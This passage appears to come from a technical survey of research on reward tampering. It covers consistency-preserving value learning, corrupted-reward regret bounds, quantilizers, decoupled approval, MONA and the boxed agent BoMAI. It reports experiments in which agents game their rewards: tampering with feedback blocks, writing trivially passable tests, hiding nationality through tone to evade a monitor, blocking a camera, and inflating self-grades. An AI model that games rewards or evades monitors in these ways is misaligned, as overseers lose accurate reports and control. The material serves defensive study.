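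The designers could also calculate $B$ from $C$. This guarantees that the two agree, but the designers would have to specify what the sensor does to the reward in every state. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most cases. Designers who could do it could have the agent maximize the expected *inner* reward and would probably need no further protection. They could also give the agent two universal priors, one over computable environments and one over computable utility functions, and hope that the priors agree closely enough.

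Everitt and Hutter leave open how much disagreement between $B$ and $C$ is tolerable, but the formulas above limit its effect for a single action. The VRL value is the expected reward under $B$, and the value in the theorem is the expected reward under $C$. If $B$ and $C$ assign every set of rewards probabilities within $\delta$ of each other, the two values differ by at most $\delta$ times the range of the rewards. With rewards from $-1$ to $1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, tampering could inflate an action's value by at most 0.02, though such gains could add up over many steps.

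They also ask whether it is enough for $B$ and $C$ to agree on average over the states an action may lead to. The value of a single action would still be correct, because it depends only on the average reward. But the agent could offset misleadingly favorable evidence in one state with misleadingly unfavorable evidence in another, and it would draw wrong conclusions from both.

The designers also need to choose the candidate utility functions carefully, because one of them might score whatever the sensor reports. If that function also has the right inner reward, it fits every reward the agent could observe, so no evidence can eliminate it. The designers can exclude such functions by using only inner-state-based candidates, which ignore the sensor. Everitt and Hutter think giving these functions a small enough prior might also make them harmless.

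### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the design on a world with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: intact, reversing the sign of the reward, always reporting $-3$, or always reporting 3. Rewards were whole numbers from $-3$ to 3. The ten candidate utility functions combined a constant, a straight line and a sine wave, and simpler functions had more weight. The agent could go directly to any state.

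The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. CP-VRL first recovered its prior over the ten candidates to high precision from two trusted states, the minimum for that many candidates and seven rewards. It then chose among the consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings led only to states with an intact sensor. States that reversed the sign of the reward usually failed the consistency test because the prior was not symmetrical, just as the swapped sensor fails after a loss in the chess example.

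The experiment confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about how often they would hold in practice. The researchers built $B$ from an exact description of what each sensor condition did to the reward, and they chose the two trusted states knowing they were sound. An agent that learned its model from experience would start with neither that description nor states it knew to be sound.

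### When the sensor fails without the agent's help

Using the observed reward in place of the inner one requires the further assumption that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Everitt and Hutter argue that corrupting a sensor usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something else. Since the agent has no incentive to corrupt the sensor under the theorem, they expect it to leave the sensor alone and learn from true rewards. They acknowledge that the agent might still corrupt the sensor by accident, or that somebody else might corrupt it.

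This is a reasonable description of a chess program that would have to search for a flaw in its own wiring. It is less convincing for a robot with a loose cable, or for a principal who sometimes presses the wrong button. Under the update rule, a single false reward permanently eliminates the true candidate, because each candidate predicts exactly one reward per state. Suppose the agent loses by accident, the principal gives $-1$, and a fault turns this into 1. The agent is now certain of $u_2$ and tries to lose every game. If the fault disappears and the next loss brings $-1$, no remaining candidate predicts that reward.

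A designer can soften the rule by letting each candidate predict the sign of the reward with, say, 99 percent reliability. After the false reward, the odds of $u_1$ to $u_2$ fall from 2:1 to 2:99, and one correct reward brings them back to 2:1. The theorem's proof still works, since it only needs the probabilities that each candidate assigns to the possible rewards to add up to 1. But this change assumes that errors are rare and independent. A fault that reversed the sign after every loss would still lead the agent to the wrong candidate, but more slowly.

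The same generalization lets the method use other kinds of evidence, such as the principal's actions or advice. Everitt and Hutter expect the consistency condition to carry over to inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent might otherwise tamper with its record of what people do. For example, the drinks assistant from the previous section has a literal-minded evidence rule that gives "yes, coffee" a probability of 2/3, but the assistant predicts that a leading question will produce that answer with probability 0.95. Because these probabilities differ, the condition rules out the leading question. It allows the neutral question, which produces the answer with probability 2/3.

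### From single actions to whole policies

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extended the idea to agents that act many times and learn from any kind of feedback. In one example, an AI system runs a city and learns what residents want through a web form. The system discovers it can fill in the form itself, and soon uses it to approve everything it does, including filling in the form.

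In this setting, a component called the reward predictor turns the feedback into a probability for each candidate reward function, much as $C$ did before. A simple predictor might treat the latest entry about any course of events as correct. If all true rewards are below 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, honest behavior is worth less than 5 in total, while entering a reward of 1 at every step for whatever has just happened is worth 10.

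The extended condition is a *corruption test* for policies. Let $\hat P$ be the predictor's belief and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the average over what the agent's own model expects to happen if it follows policy $\pi$. The agent may use $\pi$ only if, for every candidate reward function $R$,

$$\hat P_{\text{now}}(R)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\hat P_{\text{later}}(R)\big]$$

Testing whole policies can rule out a harmful plan whose first step passes the one-step condition. In its first game, the chess agent could draw and swap the signs in its sensor at the same time. The one-step condition allows this because a draw gives 0 with or without the swap. In the next game, the condition would forbid a loss because the sensor is no longer intact, and the agent would be permitted only to draw unless it repaired the sensor. The corruption test rejects the plan "swap the signs, then lose" before it starts, because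 the plan would raise the expected probability of $u_2$ to 2/3.

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way has no *direct* incentive to corrupt its feedback. They compare two policies that differ only in the feedback they generate. Whatever the environment and the true reward function, both policies lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities. If both pass the test, the agent values them equally. Everitt and Hutter concede that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since an agent with better feedback could normally use it to act differently. That advantage gives the agent a reason to prefer honest feedback in most cases, though not necessarily all.

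A more practical worry is that every policy may fail the test. The test works only if the agent cannot foresee what the predictor will learn. Suppose the agent has read the rules of chess and is sure that a loss will bring $-1$, while the predictor still gives $u_1$ a probability of 2/3. The agent expects an honest loss to raise that probability to 1, so an honest loss fails the test. If the agent will lose some games however it plays, every policy fails. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with the belief that a default policy would produce, instead of with the present belief. This resembles the counterfactual repair in the previous section.

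They also consider merging the predictor and the agent's model of the world into a single probability distribution. Every policy would then pass automatically, because a Bayesian agent cannot expect its own beliefs to shift in a particular direction. The agent from the rules example would already be certain of $u_1$. In practice, however, separate components are easier to build, and full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation.

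Removing the direct incentive does not prevent every kind of corruption. Suppose an action alters the feedback so that repeating the action receives the maximum reward. An agent that scores its plans by the predictor's present belief has no reason to seek this out, but if it takes the action once by accident, it may repeat it forever. Feedback that consists only of a reward for the present situation offers little protection, because a good situation and a corrupted one that seems good can produce the same reward. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues replaced the report with their paper on reward tampering.

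### Screening evidence in trained agents

The Bayesian agents in this work need explicit probabilities for every candidate, which ordinary deep reinforcement learning does not provide. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that screens evidence differently. Before learning from a new experience, the agent trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without. It then scores the behavior of both copies with its current estimates of reward and long-term value. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

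In one task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of 5 for a move that sends the box down. A standard learner collects this reward over and over, while the screened agent keeps moving the box up. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, the screened agents did about as well on the intended reward as agents trained on it directly. Screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

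The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, which play the same role as Everitt and Hutter's trusted states. In the box task, 300 training steps on such data were enough for every run to succeed. Without them, the screened agent behaved like the standard learner. In some cases, the method also needs an accurate view of the world. One task includes a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered, and the method worked there only when the researchers scored the copies with a model that tracked the real plants.

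Unlike CP-VRL, this agent judges new evidence by its present values, so it may reject an honest correction. Suppose a chess program has learned to avoid losing, but its principal wants it to lose to beginners and gives it a reward of 1 for doing so. The copy trained on this reward would lose more often and score lower according to the program's current estimates, so the program might discard the reward. CP-VRL would accept the same reward as evidence for $u_2$. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.

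## Acting well when some rewards are false

Value reinforcement learning removes an agent's reason to falsify its rewards, but some rewards may be false anyway. A sensor can fail, the program that computes the reward can have a bug, and the agent can deceive its supervisor. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats these and deliberate tampering as one problem. The agent has to do well as measured by the true reward without knowing which observed rewards are true.

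One of their examples is a boat-racing program that got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. Another is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

### A decision process with two rewards

The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The agent always knows which state it is in. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns it into the observed reward:

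$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

These correspond to the inner and observed rewards of value reinforcement learning. In most states, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1.

The corruption is the same on every visit to a state, so the agent cannot average it out. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies the easier case in which each reward is false with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose the true reward is 0.6 and a tenth of the readings are false. After 101 visits, about 91 readings are correct, so the median is 0.6, whereas in the shower all 101 readings are 1. Random corruption still leaves some unavoidable error, because two worlds whose true values differ by on the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ can produce the same distribution of observed rewards. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward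 and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows the agent to misread its next state at random, whereas the 2017 model assumes that the agent always reads it correctly.

The standard of success is regret, which is how much less true reward a policy $\pi$ collects than the best policy for the actual world $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi')-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

$\dot G_t$ is the expected total of true rewards over $t$ steps. If the robot could earn a true reward of 0.8 per step by baking cakes but spends 100 steps in the shower, it observes a total reward of 100, but its regret is 80. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the highest regret it can have in any world the designers consider possible.

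### Why every agent fails without assumptions

If the designers rule out no true reward function and no corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror world $\mu^-$, in which the true reward of every state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C_s(1-x)$. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves in the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step:

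$$\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)+\dot G_t(\mu^-,\pi)=t$$

Let $M$ be the highest total any policy can reach in $\mu$ and $m$ the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then $t-m$. Adding the policy's regrets in the two worlds gives

$$\big[M-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)\big]+\big[(t-m)-(t-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi))\big]=M-m$$

At least one of the two regrets is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. Choosing the world with the largest $M-m$ gives the theorem, since $M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy in that world.

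In the robot's mirror world, showering really is worth 1 and baking only 0.2, but a fault makes baking appear to be worth 0.8. If the robot bakes for 100 steps, its regret is 0 in the first world and 80 in the mirror world. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 40 in each. No policy can guarantee a regret below 40 in both worlds, because no observation distinguishes them.

### What a value learner still cannot tell

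The designers therefore have to rule something out. It might seem natural to assume that observed rewards are always close to true ones, but the boat and the shower both violate this assumption. Everitt and colleagues assume instead that corruption is limited to certain states:

- The designers know that some states are safe, for instance those where the agent is back in the laboratory.
- At most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

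The negative result also assumes an easy environment. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High true rewards are common, in that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even then, a value learner can do almost as badly as possible. This agent knows that rewards may be corrupt, treats them only as evidence, and maximizes expected *true* reward. Suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent might settle on state 6, where it observes a reward of 1. But it would observe the same rewards if states 1 and 6 were corrupt, with state 1 truly worth 1 and state 6 worth 1/6. The agent would then stay in state 6 forever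 and get 5/6 less true reward per step than it would in state 1.

With $n$ risky states, the loss can reach $1-1/n$ per step, the same as for an ordinary reward maximizer. This worst-case result holds for nearly every prior, since it only requires that the agent end up preferring one state to all others. An agent whose prior correctly reflected how sensors fail could still do well on average, but its designers would have to know a great deal about those failures to supply that prior.

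In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a high reward observed in a corrupt state. Safe states therefore do not help if their own rewards are low.

### Decoupled feedback

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ observes a reward $\hat R_s(s')$ for a randomly chosen state $s'$, or a blank if $s$ offers no information about $s'$. A corrupt state can then falsify only the rewards the agent observes while in that state.

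Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if, for each state $s'$, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

The second condition works by majority vote. Suppose at most two places in the house are corrupt, and there are five places where the robot can hear about the value of showering. In the shower and the hallway it hears 1, and in the kitchen, the bedroom and the study it hears 0. If the true value were 1, three places would have to be corrupt, so the true value must be 0. With only four places, the reports could split two against two, and the robot could not decide.

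The value learner that failed before now succeeds, in that its average regret per step approaches zero. The proof does not guarantee that this happens quickly. In the proof, the agent explores by random walk, and the bound on its expected learning time is $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. For ten states, four actions and $D=5$, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

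The sources of feedback differ in how easily they meet these conditions. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear them in many places. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is in the laboratory. In an assistance game, a human's action mostly reveals something about the states she could reach next. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-state game in which all the evidence about the human's preference comes from the second state. The agent's sensor misreports her actions there, so the agent concludes that she likes that state and stays in it. They consider this failure harder to bring about than a false reward, so agents in assistance games may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward learners.

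Decoupling works best against faulty sensors. If the supervisor is wrong about showering, the robot will hear the same wrong answer in all five places and accept it because the answers agree.

### Quantilization

Designers who have only ordinary rewards can make the agent less selective. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best one. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyze, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one uniformly at random and stays there.

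If high true rewards are common in the sense above, at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ states are worth $\delta$ or more. In the worst case, $q$ of the states on the agent's list are corrupt and worth nothing. The regret per step is then at most

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

The threshold that makes this bound smallest is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

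If 1 percent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9 and the bound is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The value learner's regret in an environment with 1,000 risky states could reach 0.999. The table uses an example with 1,000 states, ten of them corrupt, to show why the threshold matters.

| Threshold $\delta$ | States on the list, at least | Largest possible share of corrupt states | Guaranteed true reward per step | Bound on regret |
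|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A higher threshold always looks better by the observed reward, but above 0.9 the guarantee rapidly gets worse. Demski and Garrabrant object to quantilization because a designer can keep raising the threshold and seeing improvement until the agent suddenly fails. They also ask how the designer would estimate the expected error, and where the distribution the agent samples from should come from. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

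Randomizing helps because a reward maximizer seeks out the states where an error has inflated the reward. It would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. The method of randomizing also matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that sometimes takes a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer that chooses between the two states has an even chance of picking the good one.

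The same difficulty arises when the agent cannot stay in one state and has to choose among policies, because many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent choose among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. The guarantee is usually much weaker here, because an agent that has to travel spends little time in any one rewarding state. They do not consider the general method practical.

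### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favors those with higher estimated values. The last column is calculated from the definition of the quantilizer. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles, so the agent should choose with equal probability among the goal tiles and the corrupt one.

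| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.8$ | Expected for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent observed an average reward of about 0.92 but spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did far better with two or four goal tiles, where its results were close to the calculated values. With one goal tile, its results fell well below 0.45 at the two higher thresholds, so something other than the random choice of a tile must have lowered them. Individual runs varied widely because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

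The theoretical bound does not apply to this grid, because most tiles have a low true reward. With one corrupt tile in 25, the bound would be 0.36, but with a single goal tile even a perfect quantilizer loses 0.45 compared with always standing on the goal. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but that it depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones.

In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so a quantilizer might give up about 20 percent of the observed score to choose from many winning strategies. In other tasks the loss may be larger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to perform significantly worse than ordinary agents because they restrict all planning, good or bad, and does not consider the added safety worth the lost performance.

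*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a related idea for language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate $n$ of them and return the one that a reward model scores highest. The paper studies a randomized choice instead. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the average error in the chosen answer's favor grows without limit as $n$ increases under the usual method, but stays below $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$ under the randomized choice. $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the errors, and $\sigma$ controls how random the choice is. With $\sigma_r=1$ and $\sigma=2$, the limit is 0.5. The drawback is that, even with unlimited answers to choose from, the chosen one outscores an ordinary answer only about 64 percent of the time.

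### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted decoupling to neural networks. The supervisor gives approval, a rating of how good an action would be, taking into account its later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

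Suppose working has an approval of 1, and pressing a certain button has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. A standard learner receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press it. A decoupled learner that currently presses the button half the time receives an extra 5 on average for either query, so its average ratings are 6 for working and 5 for pressing. The difference is always 1 in favor of working, however often the agent presses the button.

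For policy-gradient methods, the proof is short. Let $k$ be the query, $d(k)$ the true approval and $c$ the corruption that results from the action taken. The expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[d(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The expression splits this way because the agent draws the query and the action independently. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the last factor is zero and the corruption has no effect on average.

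The researchers tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing a block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
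| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the blocks cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent moved the blocks no more often than an agent with no reason to touch them. But most of the improvement came from using approval at all, which had already reduced tampering from 78 to 18 percent. The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

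The supervisor in this experiment was unusually good because its approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out. The agent may also have had less incentive to tamper than it would in reality. *REALab* (2020) notes that the blocks play a smaller part in the agent's tasks than people do in real ones.

Independent draws are not quite enough for Q-learning. While the policy favors the button, the agent is more likely to press it and to ask about it, so questions about the button tend to coincide with inflated ratings. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to questions the agent asks often. In a small test, the agent mostly preferred the right action in 98 percent of runs with the correction, 15 percent without it, and none without decoupling.

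The proof also assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. This assumption fails when an action persuades the supervisor to approve of that specific action. Uesato and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings. It does not strictly hold in REALab either, but the method still performed well there, which suggests that it can tolerate some violations.

### Tests with language models

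In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related design by training Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. Training each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval prevented this, and the resulting code did better on separate, high-quality tests. This method does not separate the query from the action, but the overseer must give approval without seeing the action's real outcome. When approval depended on outcomes, the model could again learn to prepare a false success in one step and collect the reward in the next. The method does not prevent the model from deceiving the overseer with a single action.

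*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* compared models whose own grades set their reward with models that graded themselves but were rewarded for their actual performance. On a summarization task, the first group's grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in the second group was still about 0.55, although inflated grades earned those models nothing. Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation but did not make the grades accurate, so a designer who used them as decoupled feedback for another agent would be relying on false evidence. The study covered only two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it gave the second group a reward that no one could corrupt.

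### Evidence that the assumptions fail

Designers can check an assumed limit on the number of corrupt states if they have a slower but more reliable way to measure the true reward, such as careful human inspection. If 1 percent of states were corrupt, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them only about 5 percent of the time. Finding ten corrupt states in the sample would suggest that about 3 percent are corrupt, which raises the quantilizer's best bound from 0.19 to about 0.32. Designers should also inspect the states above the threshold separately, since the agent will choose among those. With a threshold of 0.9 and a limit of 1 percent, at most a tenth of the states above the threshold should be corrupt. A larger share would mean more corrupt states than the designers assumed, or fewer good ones. A single false reward in a state labeled safe is enough to refute the assumption that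 the state is safe.

With decoupled feedback, disagreement among the reports can show that the assumed limit on corruption is wrong. If at most one place is corrupt and five places report on the shower, at least four reports must agree, so a three-to-two split refutes the limit. Two votes with one differing report each also refute it if those reports come from different places. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the reports would also agree if the supervisor were mistaken. To detect that error, the designers need a judgment from someone who does not share the supervisor's information or biases.

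A reward that changes between visits to the same state violates a different assumption, that corruption is fixed. This matters most if the change follows one of the agent's actions, because the agent may then be able to create new corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues leave this case open and give Ring and Orseau's delusion box as an example.

Designers can test the assumption behind decoupled approval in a simulation where they know the true ratings. They let the agent press a button that tampers with the ratings, then check the ratings for several actions. If pressing the button raises the rating for working from 1 to 11 and the rating for pressing from 0 to 10, the assumption holds, because both ratings rise by 10. If the rating for pressing rises to 15 instead, the tampering favors pressing, and the agent may learn to press the button even though it draws its queries independently of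 the actions it takes.

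## Limiting the agent's time horizon and its departures from a mentor

The argument that a capable agent will seize its reward assumes that the agent plans far ahead and is willing to experiment. A designer can keep the reward and remove one of these conditions by limiting how far ahead the agent plans or how much its behavior departs from that of a trusted person, called a mentor.

### An agent that plans for one episode

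Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator asks to leave early, the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step of the episode, and the door opens only after that.

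BoMAI maximizes reward only within the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode's rewards are final. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step. If it persuaded the operator after step 40 to go out and take over the building, it would lose the 36 in reward it expected from the remaining 60 steps and gain no reward in return.

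At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects its most probable model of the world and plans with that model alone. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions instead. The probability $p_i$ of this in episode $i$ is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it about the world and the mentor, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]\le\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

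where $\eta$ is the constant of proportionality, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the agent's prior, and $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the prior probabilities of the mentor's true policy and the true world. The sum is finite because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If the bound were 5, the mentor's probability of taking over could reach 10 percent in at most 500 episodes on average. In the limit, BoMAI collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses.

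### What BoMAI has to believe

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but the agent still has to learn this. As with the box and camera hypotheses, its past rewards fit both a model in which the reward is what the operator types and one in which it is whatever the computer's memory contains. If it believed the second model, BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually changes the stored reward.

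Cohen and colleagues therefore give less weight to models that need more memory to compute what happens during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells for this gets a weight proportional to $\lambda^\ell$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=1/2$, 20 extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million. A model may use unlimited memory between episodes. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards should need extra memory to track the outside world during the episode.

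A model is *benign* if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent causes in the same episode. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model.

The evidence for this assumption is thin, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as preliminary. For each of ten standard reinforcement learning tasks, they found the smallest neural network that did better than the median agent. Larger environments generally needed wider networks, from 20 units for a task with two state variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. But these tasks are unrelated to each other, while the assumption concerns adding the outside world to a model of the same room.

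A stronger memory penalty also makes BoMAI more dependent on its mentor. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, halving $\lambda$ reduces $w(\mu)$ by a factor of roughly $2^{1000}$ and raises the bound on the mentor's involvement by about the same factor. The designer has to choose a fixed $\lambda$, and the theorem does not determine which value is small enough.

The safety result also gives no definite guarantee for the period before the limit. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but their argument for this is informal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, treat the agent's model as a black box, which has the advantage that designers do not have to interpret it to find the room or the reward.

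BoMAI is far too demanding to compute, and it can only do work that an operator can judge before leaving the room. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. It could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider this threat weak, because the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. They propose a room that is a glass box inside two layers of vacuum and concrete, with explosives that destroy everything if a vacuum fails.

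### Training for one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues apply the short horizon to systems that developers can actually train. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), replaces all later rewards with an overseer's approval of the present action:

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2r_{i+2}+\cdots\quad\longrightarrow\quad r_i+r^A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The researchers use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. So if approval does not depend on outcomes, the agent gains nothing by preparing a deception for later, even without a sealed room.

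The programming task in the last section was one of three tests. In another, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

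Both training methods reduced the monitor's penalty to less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more skeptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the application. The same change did not affect the MONA model's performance, which was about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

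The monitor does not seem to have caused the hidden signals. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still used tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third test is a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. It receives 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. If the intended route took 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera took 25, their total rewards would be 0.90 and 1.75. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task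 reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon was long enough for good performance and short enough that the agent didn't block the camera, but a designer would have to find that horizon.

This is good evidence that shortening the horizon can remove the incentive for multi-step tricks. However, the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so the evidence about longer plans comes from the grid world. In the programming task, the model could still cheat in a single step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output.

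MONA agents will almost always collect less observed reward than ordinary ones. They may also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. One example from Farquhar and colleagues is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first mistook for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems too limited to justify the loss in performance.

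### Acting on the worst plausible model

A designer who needs an agent with a long horizon can instead discourage untested actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. If $\mathcal M^\beta$ is this set, the agent follows the policy

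$$\pi^\beta:=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. Each plan therefore counts for what it is worth in the least favorable model in the set. Unlike the worst case in the Choquet integral, this one compares whole models.

Suppose a camera reports an agent's results and the agent has three models. In model A, the reward is whatever the camera records. In models B and C, the reward reflects the real results. In C, an untested way of working also causes an accident.

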